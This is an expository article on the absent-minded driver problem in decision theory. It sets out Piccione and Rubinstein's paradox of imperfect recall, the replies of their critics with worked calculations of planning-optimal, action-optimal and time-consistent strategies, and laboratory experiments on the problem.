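# Piccione and Rubinstein's replies to their critics on the absent-minded driver

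## The driver's problem and the two answers that conflict

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory about a person who must make the same choice twice and cannot tell the first occasion from the second. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised it in the 1990s. In their example, a plan that is best before the journey can look mistaken during it, although the driver's wishes have not changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Other theorists disagreed with them, and to some extent with one another, about whether the example contains a paradox.

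The article that introduced the problem began as a Tel Aviv University working paper, Piccione and Rubinstein (1994), *On the interpretation of decision problems with imperfect recall*. *Games and Economic Behavior* published it in 1997 in a "Special Issue on Imperfect Recall". The Dutch national library's catalogue lists nine papers in the issue: the original article, seven responses, and a closing piece, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, in which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) sort and answer the responses. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, called the example "provocative and worth having" but denied that it contains a paradox. Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, thought it had "touched a nerve" and found it hard to believe that such a small game could draw so much out of so many eminent people.

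### The trip

A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home. To get there, he has to take the motorway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, also rule out outside help, so he cannot leave himself a note.

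Game theorists draw such a problem as a tree that branches wherever someone has to choose. An *information set* is a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart. The driver's two intersections form one information set. To determine what he remembers, Piccione and Rubinstein list his experience at each point, meaning the information sets he has met and the actions he has taken. Perfect recall requires this list to be the same at every point within an information set. The driver has *imperfect recall* because his list is "intersection" at the first intersection and "intersection, continue, intersection" at the second. Imperfect recall means that he forgets something he knew or did earlier in the same problem.

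The driver has an extreme form of imperfect recall called *absentmindedness*, in which one path passes through the same information set more than once. Someone who chooses a password and later cannot recall it also has imperfect recall, but he is not absentminded in this sense, because he knows he has already chosen. The driver does not know whether he has already made a choice.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already modelled a pair of bridge partners as one player who forgets. He adds that most later theory assumed perfect recall because theorists such as Reinhard Selten considered it part of being rational. Harold Kuhn, who distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, excluded absentminded cases from his definition of a game. The vocabulary has since settled, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026),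 in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, define these terms in essentially the same way and still name the driver as a standard case.

### Without chance devices

Suppose first that the driver can only decide to exit or to continue. Since he cannot tell the intersections apart, his decision applies to both. If he plans to exit, he leaves at the first intersection and gets a payoff of 0, while continuing takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. Neither plan gets him home, but continuing is better.

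Now he reaches an intersection. Let α be his probability of being at the first one. He planned to continue, and a driver who continues passes both intersections on every trip, so α = 1/2 seems right. If he exits here, he expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If he keeps to the plan he gets 1, so exiting now looks better than the plan he earlier judged best.

Exiting would still be a bad policy, because a driver who exits whenever he reaches an intersection leaves at the first one and gets 0. Piccione and Rubinstein also point out that the argument for exiting becomes circular when the driver reflects on it. If he infers that he would already have exited at any earlier intersection, then he must now be at the first, so α is 1 and he should drive on. But if he had reasoned that way earlier, he would have driven on then too, and α drops back to 1/2.

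Piccione and Rubinstein find the example interesting because two principles that both sound harmless conflict in it. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again when carrying it out, unless his information or preferences have changed, so the driver should continue. The second is that a person should at each moment choose whatever has the highest expected payoff given what he then believes, so the driver should exit.

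### With a die at every intersection

The two answers still conflict if the driver can randomize instead of always taking the same action. A *behavioural strategy* is a plan that fixes a probability for each action, with a fresh draw at every decision point. The fresh draw matters because a single coin tossed in the bar would only choose between the two original plans, worth 0 and 1, so the expected payoff could not exceed 1. A coin tossed at each intersection gets him home a quarter of the time and to the motel a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 1.25.

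Let p be the probability of continuing at an intersection. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so before the trip the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This expected payoff peaks at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. It has a squared term because absentmindedness makes one probability apply twice on the same journey. Without absentmindedness, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at any one information set, and some plan without randomization always does at least as well as the best randomized plan, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to John Isbell.

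To re-examine the plan on the road, the driver needs a value for α. Let q be the continuing probability he believes is in force. *Frequency beliefs* give each intersection a probability in proportion to how often the plan leads there. Over 300 trips with q = 2/3 he visits the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times, so 300 of his 500 visits are to the first and α = 3/5. In general

α = 1/(1 + q).

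This looks like Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, but the likeness is only in the notation, since the quantity 1 + q counts visits and can exceed one. (The authors also find reasonable a second rule, "Z-consistency", which shares out each complete trip's probability among the intersections on it. It agrees with frequency beliefs in the case without dice, and the puzzle survives under either.)

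Suppose the driver now picks a new p for the whole rest of the trip. If he is at the first intersection, everything still lies ahead and the new plan is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4 by exiting and 1 by continuing, which averages 4 − 3p. He therefore maximises

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (7α − 3)/(6α), and substituting α = 1/(1 + q) gives p = (4 − 3q)/6. A driver who left the bar with the best plan, q = 2/3, now prefers p = 1/3. By his estimate on the road, the change raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. He would keep p = 2/3 only if he were certain he had not yet passed an intersection, a belief the authors call unreasonable.

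The table gives the same calculation for several starting plans.

| Continuing probability in force (q) | Worth before the trip | Belief in being at the first intersection (α) | Probability he would switch to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 5/4 | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| 4/9 | 32/27 | 9/13 | 4/9 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan *time consistent* if a driver at an intersection, with beliefs that fit the plan, would not prefer any other plan for the whole rest of the trip. Solving q = (4 − 3q)/6, where q is the probability of continuing, shows that the only time-consistent plan is to continue with probability 4/9 and exit with probability 5/9. Before the trip, this plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the driver would get by tossing a coin at each intersection. The best plan before the trip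 is therefore not time consistent.

The texts contain two slips in these numbers. In one place the 1997 reply gives the time-consistent plan as *continuing* with probability 5/9, and in one place the original article gives the best plan as *exiting* with probability 2/3. Both swap exit and continue. A driver who continues with probability 5/9 would want to switch to continuing with probability 7/18, and one who exits with probability 2/3 has an expected payoff of only 1. Both texts give the right figures elsewhere.

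Piccione and Rubinstein do not recommend 4/9 either. Their original article describes commitment to the best advance plan as "obviously the normative rule of behavior", and most of the critics reach p = 2/3 by their own arguments. Time consistency is a deliberately demanding test. It assumes that the driver at an intersection can decide what he will do at the next one, which Piccione and Rubinstein concede is naive if he knows he may revise the plan again when he gets there.

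### Why this is not an ordinary change of mind

Economists were already familiar with people abandoning their plans. In the kind of case Robert Strotz studied in the 1950s, a person's tastes change over time, so he no longer wants what he had planned for himself. People may also abandon a plan when they learn something new, such as the outcome of a chance event.

The driver ranks home, motel and disaster in the same order throughout. He also learns nothing new by reaching an intersection, because every trip takes him to the first one and he knew that in the bar. The only change between making the plan and carrying it out is that the moment he planned for has arrived. In *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, Rabinowicz similarly finds it odd that the driver re-evaluates his strategy because of a change in circumstances that he expected all along. Rabinowicz also argues that the driver only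 appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

The driver does, however, now have a belief about where he is. His probability of being at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first, which came from the same rule he is now reconsidering, whereas a farmer's probability of rain does not depend on whether he decides to plant. In their closing comments, Piccione and Rubinstein mention one possible resolution, without committing themselves to it. Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, on which much of economics relies, assumes that the possible states of the world do not depend on the act, so one might refuse to maximise expected payoff when they do.

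### What the original article was for

The driver was not the centre of the article, although its authors expected him to get most of the attention. Their subject was the standard model of a decision problem, the tree with its information sets, and how much it leaves unsaid once the decision maker can forget. In their reply they list four questions that the usual reading of the model does not answer:

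1. What can the decision maker decide? In particular, can he decide when to make a decision?
2. When does he decide? Is there a planning stage, or does he decide only at the moment of acting?
3. Can he change his strategy while carrying it out, and if he does, can he change it again?
4. Can he use random devices?

With perfect recall, these questions don't matter, because the best plan made in advance is still the best at every later point, whether the decision maker settles everything at the outset or decides as he goes along. With imperfect recall, the answers can determine the result, and not only for absentminded people. Suppose someone learns a useful fact early but will forget it before he has to act on it. He may do better to wait until he learns the fact, decide then what he will do later, and remember only that decision. The tree does not specify whether he is able to do this.

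The article was also meant to show the limits of this conflict. It proves that the best plans and the time-consistent plans coincide in a class of problems without absentmindedness. Battigalli describes these as problems where the decision maker may forget his own choices but always remembers what he knew about chance events. The fourth question becomes pressing only with absentmindedness, because only then can randomizing do better than every plan that doesn't randomize.

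That fourth question divided the authors from Aumann and colleagues, who had supposed that Piccione and Rubinstein would agree that the case without dice is not particularly interesting. They did not agree. In their reply they hold that the paradox appears "in full strength" there. Rationality, they argue, is always a matter of choosing well from a given set of alternatives, and they see no reason why that set must include randomising devices. It may, but a driver does not obviously have one to hand. (The second hand of a watch would serve, though a driver with a watch could also work out how far he had come.)

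The arithmetic gives them some support. With dice, a driver who supposes that he would have made the same revision at any earlier intersection changes his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 5/12, and approaches 4/9. Without dice, the same reasoning makes him switch between "continue" and "exit" forever, because neither plan is time consistent. Letting him reconsider only his present action, with his behaviour at the other intersection fixed, does not help either. Aumann and colleagues favour this test, but Wei Dai notes in a blog post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver* that no plan passes it without dice. If the driver's plan is to continue, exiting just this once seems to be worth 2 instead of 1. If his plan is to exit, he must be at the first intersection, and continuing just this once would earn him 4 instead of 0.

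## Whether the driver controls only his present choice

The driver who changes his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3 on the road assumes that the new probability will also apply at the next intersection, if he reaches one. Most of the critics hold that he controls only his present choice. Piccione and Rubinstein sort the replies by whether the driver has a planning stage before the trip and whether he can control his later actions.

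Aumann and colleagues keep the planning stage but give the driver control only over his current action. Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) has no planning stage and treats the driver as two agents. Battigalli and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern let the driver revise his plan under restrictions. Lipman's driver assumes that the strategy he picks at an intersection will hold there and at any later one.

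| Approach | Planning stage? | What the driver controls at an intersection | Exit probability he would stand by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's re-planner | Yes | His present action and all later ones | 5/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | Yes | His present action | 1/3 |
| Gilboa | No | His present action | 1/3 |
| Battigalli | Yes | His present action, and his behaviour at information sets the plan would never have reached | 1/3 |
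| Halpern | Yes | The whole plan, but only the first time he reaches the information set | 1/3 |
| The approach Lipman describes | Not needed | His present action and all later ones | 5/9 |

The planning stage makes no difference to the exit probability. A driver who can bind his later self exits with probability 5/9, and every restriction on that power in the table returns the probability to 1/3.

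A person with perfect recall can test a plan by changing one action at a time and leaving the rest alone. If no single change improves the plan, no combination of changes will either. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property, and it fails once the decision maker can forget.

### Changing one action at a time

Aumann and colleagues base their argument on two observations, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote. The first is that a driver at one intersection "can determine the action only there, and not at the other intersection". The second is that any reasoning that holds at one intersection must also hold at the other, and that the driver knows this.

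They therefore ask less of a plan than time consistency does. A plan is *action-optimal* if the driver cannot gain by changing only his present action, while his behaviour at the other intersection stays as the plan has it. Suppose the plan is to continue with probability 2/3, so that frequency beliefs put him at the first intersection with probability 3/5. If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second:

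exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues now from the first intersection, he will reach the second and follow the plan there, exiting a third of the time for 4 and continuing two thirds of the time for 1. That is worth 2. If he is already at the second intersection, continuing takes him to the motel for 1:

continue now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

If the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3, continuing and exiting now are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other plan passes this test. If he expects to continue with probability q, continuing now beats exiting now by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is positive when q is below 2/3 and negative when it is above. But because he is indifferent at 2/3, he also has no reason to roll the die rather than exit for certain just this once.

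Piccione and Rubinstein had already set out this test, called "modified multiself consistency", in their original article, and they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for discussions that shaped it. They also proved that every planning-optimal strategy passes it in any decision problem of the kind they study. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) draw the practical lesson that "one should do what one planned to do".

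The payoffs in the driver's example suggest why the result holds. The expression 4 − 6q is the slope, at p = q, of 4p − 3p², the value of the trip as judged in the bar. A small change to the plan alters his behaviour at both intersections, and its effect on that value is the sum of the effects at each intersection, weighted by how often the plan takes him there. Frequency beliefs apply the same weights on the road. Where the value is highest, the weighted gain from continuing at the first intersection equals the weighted loss from continuing at the second.

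Whether the best plan remains optimal when the driver controls only his present choice depends on his beliefs. Under Z-consistent beliefs, a driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 assigns probability 2/3, instead of 3/5, to being at the first intersection. Exiting now is then worth 4/3 and continuing now 5/3, so the best plan is no longer optimal. The result also depends on how the model describes what the driver can tell apart. Board (2003), in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups, and constructs a planning-optimal strategy that is not action-optimal.

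### Bad plans that pass

The converse of the theorem is false even in the standard model. Consider an example with the same two intersections, but with payoffs of 2 at the first exit, 0 at the second exit and 3 at the motel. Always continuing is the best plan, and it passes the test. The driver thinks he is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting now would be worth 1 on average, while driving on would be worth 3.

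Always exiting also passes the test. A driver with that plan is certain that he is at the first intersection. The test holds his behaviour at the next intersection fixed, so if he drove on, he would exit there and get 0 instead of 2. He therefore exits, although a better plan would have given him 3. Continuing with probability 1/3 also passes, because exiting and continuing are then both worth 3/2. Judged in the bar, this plan is worth 5/3, the lowest value of any available plan.

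In this example, the driver would benefit from the power that Aumann and colleagues deny him. If a driver who always exits could also choose for the next intersection, he would see that continuing at both gives a payoff of 3. The only time-consistent plan here is the best one. With the original payoffs, however, the same power would lead him to abandon the best plan, so neither test is reliably the better guide.

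Forgetting can cause this problem even without absentmindedness. The original article has an example in which a person makes a move, forgets which one, and then has to make a second move that matches it. One matching pair is better than the other, but a person who expects to follow the worse pair gains nothing by changing only one of the moves.

Aumann and colleagues answer that because the driver is absentminded, he can coordinate his choices at the intersections only before he starts out. He should therefore choose the best plan while still in the bar, and the action-stage test then confirms that he need not depart from it. This works well for a driver who did stop to plan. But in the example above, a driver who finds himself at the wheel without a plan has several action-optimal plans to choose from, and the test does not rank them.

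Piccione and Rubinstein object more generally that there is no compelling reason to treat these assumptions as the only way to understand a tree with information sets, though they call them "possible and even plausible". The tree does not specify whether a decision at one point carries over to another.

### Whether a change now is evidence about later

The original article describes two extreme assumptions the driver may make when he considers a change. He may treat his behaviour at any other visit to the information set as fixed, whatever he does now. Or he may expect to follow the rule he adopts now if the same situation comes up again. Piccione and Rubinstein find some intuitive appeal in both but regard neither as universally valid.

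Aumann and colleagues dismiss the driver's control over his choice at the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process convinces a driver that his change of mind is a one-off, and not evidence of how he will behave later, when he knows that he may soon face identical circumstances.

The question has some force because the critics themselves observe that the same reasoning must hold at both intersections. A driver who finds a good argument for exiting now has reason to expect that he would find it equally good at the other. Aumann and colleagues can reply that the one-off change is only a supposition for testing a plan. If the plan passes, the driver never makes the change, and his reasoning is the same at both intersections.

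This question is part of an older dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. *Causal* decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, while *evidential* decision theory also counts what the act would indicate. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe Wolfgang Schwarz's analysis, which applies both theories to the driver. In the causal version, the driver treats his choice at the other exit as fixed, and the analysis recovers the answer of continuing with probability 2/3. In the evidential version, he assumes that he uses the same probability at every exit, which gives about 0.53 with frequency beliefs.

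That also differs from the re-planner's 4/9. The re-planner assumes that his new choice will determine what he does later, but he keeps his old belief about where he is. An evidential driver also treats the choice as evidence about the intersection he may already have passed, so his belief changes too. Piccione and Rubinstein ask only about later behaviour, but a driver who takes their question seriously may also have to consider what his choice implies about the earlier intersection.

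Aumann and colleagues concede that one can imagine scenarios in which their observations fail, but complain that Piccione and Rubinstein "have yet to adduce an explicit scenario that does display a paradox". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that they do not see what this could mean. They compare it to asking someone to produce the barber of the logical puzzle, who shaves exactly those people who never shave themselves. They argue that they have already supplied a scenario if the driver's way of reasoning may count as part of it. But if his reasoning has to follow from assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour, then by definition no scenario could show a paradox.

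The barber is a risky comparison for Piccione and Rubinstein because the usual conclusion is that no such barber can exist, and their critics could say the same of a driver who controls an intersection he is not at. It is also hard to construct a concrete case of such control. Suppose the driver makes a new resolution at the first intersection and carries it to the second. If he also remembers what he decided in the bar, he can see that the two differ and infer that he has already passed an exit, so he is no longer absentminded. The new resolution would have to guide him without his noticing that it is new. A change of habit might work like that, but the reply does not develop such a case.

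### Gilboa's two agents

Gilboa removes the repeated information set. In his version, as Milano and Perea describe it, the driver becomes two agents with the same interests. Nature chooses at random which of them acts at the first intersection, and the other acts at the second if the car gets that far. Neither knows which role he has. Because no agent acts twice, nobody in the game is absentminded.

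Let the agents continue with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If agent 1 goes first, the pair can expect q₁(4 − 3q₂), and if agent 2 goes first, q₂(4 − 3q₁). Each order is equally likely, so the average is

2(q₁ + q₂) − 3q₁q₂.

Raising q₁ changes the expected payoff at the rate 2 − 3q₂. Agent 1 is therefore indifferent when agent 2 continues with probability 2/3, and vice versa. If both continue with probability 2/3, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair of choices is an *equilibrium*. It is the only equilibrium in which the agents behave alike, and its expected payoff is 4/3, the same as that of the driver's best plan.

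The two-agent version also makes the beliefs less strange. If his partner continues two thirds of the time, an agent always gets a turn when he is first but only two thirds of the time when he is second, so he gets a turn on 5/6 of trips. Getting a turn therefore gives him information, and the ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5 that he is at the first intersection. Exiting and continuing are then each worth 8/5.

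These are the same numbers as in the test for action-optimality. Lipman writes in the abstract of his note that Gilboa and Aumann et al. are "making essentially the same argument", and the arithmetic supports this. Their agreement on 1/3 should therefore count as only one argument for that answer.

Gilboa claims in his abstract that decision problems "can and should" be modeled so that no path passes through the same information set twice, and that the paradox comes from a model that violates basic, often implicit, foundations of decision theory. Milano and Perea lend this some support. Savage's theory requires the possible states of the world to be mutually exclusive and independent of the act, and they find that only Gilboa's approach, among the earlier ones they review, meets both conditions. "I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit" are not mutually exclusive, since both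 can come true on a single trip.

Piccione and Rubinstein object that Gilboa defines the problem away. They had asked what happens if the driver can control his action at a later intersection, and that question can't be asked if the driver is modeled as separate agents. They also doubt that the game describes anything. The physical situation contains only one man, and they find it hard to believe that anybody would see himself as two selves, equally likely to act first, each taking the other's action as absolutely given.

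The game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the agent who continues goes first and the pair gets home. The other half, they leave at the first exit. The average payoff is 2, more than the driver's maximum of 4/3, but he cannot copy this arrangement because he cannot tell his two selves apart. Ruling out this equilibrium requires assuming that the agents behave alike. The obvious reason to assume this is that they are the same person, but the model sets that fact aside when it lets each agent change his choice while the other's stays fixed. Milano and Perea likewise argue that the agents are time-slices of one person with the same powers of reasoning, so if one chose differently, the other probably would too.

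Piccione and Rubinstein object mainly to Gilboa's claim to have the *correct* model. Lipman supports them on this. He writes in his abstract that much of the discussion assumes there is "one true" model of how a forgetful agent views his situation, and that this assumption confuses some of the issues.

### Drivers in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether forgetful people depart from their plans, but they cannot show what the driver ought to do. Two pairs of economists have tried to study the driver's problem with real subjects.

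Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argue that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make subjects absentminded, or check that they are. They instead tested Gilboa's game, in which a different person chooses at each intersection. The two players had the same payoffs, and neither knew who chose first. When Huck and Müller repeatedly matched subjects with new partners at random, they found "strong support" for the equilibrium that coincides with the driver's best plan.

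In *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, Deck and Sarangi (2006) also had subjects play repeatedly with the same partner. Those pairs settled into one player exiting and the other staying. So subjects found the equilibrium that is unavailable to the driver as soon as they could coordinate, which is good evidence about Gilboa's game and a reason not to confuse it with the original problem. Deck and Sarangi add that a second person introduces motives the driver does not have, such as concern about gambling with someone else's money.

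They tried to make individuals forget. Their 54 subjects, students at the University of Arkansas, used handheld devices in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, they saw a road map with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay, while also matching letters for ten cents each. Every map appeared twice, never in consecutive periods. The choice a subject made the first time applied to the first exit, and the choice made the second time applied to the second exit. In a later memory test, subjects averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, where guessing would give 7.

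The table shows where subjects ended up on four of the maps. On the top two, which have the structure of the driver's problem, the best plan without a die is to stay, but exiting looks better on the road. On the bottom two, staying is best both in advance and on the road. Payoffs are in dollars, for the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road.

| Payoffs | Exit probability in the best plan | Took first exit | Took second exit | Stayed to the end |
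|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 1/3 | 65% | 14% | 22% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 1/4 | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 0 | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 0 | 64% | 18% | 18% |

Subjects exited far more often on the top two maps than the best plan allows. In a final phase without time pressure, Deck and Sarangi asked subjects for a single choice that would apply at both exits. On each of these two maps, more than half of the subjects chose to stay although they had earlier taken the first exit. Deck and Sarangi consider this consistent with the paradox.

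The comparison is not quite fair to the subjects, because they could not randomise in the planning phase. A consistent person who had to give one answer for the 1, 5, 2 map would say "stay", but would take the first exit a third of the time if free to follow the best randomised plan on the road. This explains part of the 65 per cent, but not most of it.

The 2, 5, 4 map raises a more serious doubt. If a subject plans to stay, exiting on the road is worth 3.50 on average and staying is worth 4, so the subject has no reason to exit under either the plan or the re-planner's reasoning. Yet 64 per cent took the first exit, almost the same share as on the 1, 5, 2 map. Deck and Sarangi call the result perplexing. With five seconds to choose, many subjects may simply have seen the 5 at the second exit and tried to get it.

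## When a plan may be revised and what the trip is worth on the road

A person who reconsiders a plan partway through may control more than her present action but not everything that follows. Battigalli proposes a rule that assumes this intermediate degree of control. The difficulty in his main example is that someone forgets a fact she once knew; the example does not involve absentmindedness.

### A gamble with a forgotten outcome

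In Battigalli's example, a gambler can stop at once for a payoff of 3 or play. If she plays, she receives 2 and sees a chance move that comes out left or right with equal probability. She can then leave with the 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the outcome and has to call "left" or "right". A correct call pays 5 if the outcome was left and 6 if it was right. A wrong call pays nothing, and she loses the 2.

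Her best plan is to play, leave if the outcome is left, go on if it is right, and then call "right". This is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4.

Suppose the outcome is left. The plan tells her to leave and get 2, but if she controlled all her later actions, she would rather continue and call "left" to get 5. The best plan is therefore not time consistent, and neither is any other plan in this problem.

Battigalli finds it hard to make sense of this. By the time the gambler has to call, she will have forgotten the outcome, and nothing will seem unusual, because she also reaches this point under the plan when the outcome is right. She will assume that she kept to the plan, infer that the outcome was right, and call "right". She would therefore lose the 2 by going on after left. In his view, a plan includes both instructions and what she should believe about her own past at each later point.

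He therefore calls a plan *constrained time consistent* if, at every information set the plan reaches, the decision maker cannot gain by changing her action there together with her later behaviour at information sets the plan does not reach. He allows the changes at unreached sets because she knows, on arriving at one, that she has left the old plan.

This extra power matters for the plan of stopping for 3. Suppose the gambler plans to stop and expects that, if she did play, she would leave with 2 whatever the outcome. Changing only her present action would lower her payoff from 3 to 2, so stopping is action-optimal. But because her plan never reaches the rest of the game, Battigalli's test lets her revise everything there too. Playing is then worth 4, so stopping fails the test.

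An inferior plan still passes. If she goes on after left, calls "left", and leaves after right, her expected payoff is ½ × 5 + ½ × 2 = 3.5. If she went on after right, she would only make a wrong call. To switch to the best plan, she would have to change what she does after left, what she does after right and her call all at once, and the inferior plan already reaches all three information sets.

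Battigalli proves that every planning-optimal strategy is constrained time consistent, and that every constrained time-consistent strategy is action-optimal. For the driver, constrained time consistency is equivalent to action-optimality, because every plan reaches his only information set.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept the rule for teams whose members have trouble communicating. But they deny that someone who loses information must also lose the decision based on it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer but still able to send the order to fire. A gambler who could send her later self such an order would go on after either outcome and expect ½ × 5 + ½ × 6 = 5.5.

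Battigalli had foreseen something like this. He writes that if the gambler can change what she will later believe, the model should include that ability, which would make it a different decision problem. He seems right, because if she remembers an order to call "left", she knows the outcome was left and can distinguish two points that she cannot distinguish in the tree. The officer's case shows that real forgetting may be less complete than the tree implies. That supports Piccione and Rubinstein's general complaint about the model, but it does not show that the best plan fails in the problem as drawn.

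### Replanning only at the first visit

Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) restricts when the decision maker may revise his plan. Under what Halpern calls *gt-consistency*, a driver who reviews his plan at an intersection assumes he is at the first one. His probability α of being there is then 1, and he chooses p to maximise 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar, so he again continues with probability 2/3. Halpern shows that under this assumption planning-optimal and time-consistent plans coincide in a class of problems that includes the driver's.

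Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to understand and can think of one justification for it. A driver who wants to change his plan might reason that he would have changed it at the first opportunity, so this must be the first. But if he can learn something from wanting to change the plan, he should also learn something from not wanting to. A driver who approves his plan at the first intersection would approve it again at the second, so his approval gives him no reason to rule out being at the second.

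The justification is circular. If α is 1, the driver wants to keep p = 2/3. But a driver who keeps it may be at either intersection, so α falls to 3/5, and he now wants p = 1/3. If wanting to change proves that he is at the first intersection, α returns to 1 and he again wants to keep p = 2/3.

Halpern and Pass (2022) suggest a better defence in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. If reaching an intersection prompts the driver to reconsider, he will always reconsider at the first intersection before he can do so at the second. Any new rule he adopts would therefore apply from the first intersection onwards, and its value there is 4p − 3p². The driver can accept this and still be unsure which intersection he is at.

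Halpern and Pass give each exit the probability that the driver *reaches* it, which is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second. These probabilities need not add up to one. Milano and Perea, discussing an earlier version of the paper, object that this makes the driver certain he is at the first exit, when the problem is about his uncertainty. The objection has less force when the numbers are read as chances of reaching an exit.

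### Remembering the plan itself

The second part of Halpern's paper starts from the observation that the model's information sets don't specify whether a person remembers which strategy he is following. This hardly matters with perfect recall, because he can work out the best strategy again whenever he needs it. But if his recall is imperfect, he may need to remember which one he chose.

Halpern and Pass give an example similar to Battigalli's gamble. A person sees whether a chance move goes left or right, and can then stop for 2 or continue. If he continues, he forgets the outcome and has to match it, getting 3 if he succeeds and −6 if he fails. He can plan to continue only after left, or only after right, and either plan is worth 2.5 if he remembers it. If he forgets which plan he chose, he has to guess, and continuing is worth −1.5 on average, so he would do better to stop every time.

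Halpern's remedy is a formal language, adapted from computer science, that can express what the decision maker knows about the strategy in use. Each agent has a "local state" that records what he keeps track of, which can include his strategy and any changes he has made to it. A modeller must then specify whether a driver who makes a new resolution will still have it at the next intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein welcome this part of the paper, calling it the only contribution to the symposium that tries to enrich the model in the way they think it needs.

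Halpern and Pass expect this richer model to give a deeper understanding of imperfect recall. In their own paper, they keep the standard tree with its information sets and adapt *sequential equilibrium* to players with imperfect recall. This solution concept requires good choices even at points a player did not expect to reach. Their main definition has players commit to a strategy in advance. They also build a separate game to represent the re-planner. In it, chance gives the driver an opportunity to reconsider at each intersection with some small probability, at most once per trip, and he remembers having had it.

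As that probability shrinks towards zero, the best plan for the enlarged game approaches continuing with probability 2/3 at an ordinary intersection and with probability 1/3 from the moment an opportunity to reconsider arises. These two probabilities seemed to conflict in the original problem, but here the driver can adopt both while still in the bar. The opportunity is also new information. Because it is equally likely to arise on any visit to an intersection, the ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives a probability of 3/5 that he is at the first.

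This comes close to the explicit scenario that Aumann and colleagues asked for, but it does not show a paradox. The driver is right to switch to 1/3, and his advance plan includes the switch. Whether he should switch depends on what prompts the review. He should keep 2/3 if every intersection prompts one, but if reviews are rare and come at random, he should switch when he gets one. The original tree does not specify which case applies.

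Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, trace part of the difficulty to information sets, which mix the rules of a game with the players' mental abilities. They describe the two separately. In their version of the problem, the driver receives the message "You are at a crossing" at each intersection. By the second intersection he has received it twice, so under the rules he has been given enough information to know where he is. He is absentminded only because he remembers just the latest message.

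They show that every standard information structure, including the driver's, can arise from some combination of messages and memory. Even a forgetful player can have a structure that looks like perfect recall, if the rules gave him more information than he kept. But their model covers memory of messages and past actions, not memory of intentions, which is the subject of the dispute over re-planning.

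### Why the trip seems worth more at an intersection

A driver who has no thought of changing his plan still faces a puzzle. In the bar, continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 4/3. From the second intersection onwards the same plan is worth 2, because he exits a third of the time for 4 and otherwise gets 1. With frequency beliefs, the trip is therefore worth

3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5

when he reaches an intersection. Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, point out that the driver in the bar would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip. At the first exit he would refuse it, although he had been certain all along that he would get there.

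Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the value of a trip in progress is not well defined without further assumptions. They therefore assign probabilities to pairs consisting of a complete trip and an intersection on it. One method divides each trip's probability equally among its intersections, which gives Z-consistent beliefs. The other gives every visit the full probability of its trip and then rescales the total to one, which gives frequency beliefs. The table applies both methods to nine typical trips with p = 2/3.

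| Where the trip ends | Trips | Payoff | Intersections reached | Weight if each trip counts once | Weight if each visit counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/9 | 3/15 |
| Home | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Average payoff | | | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

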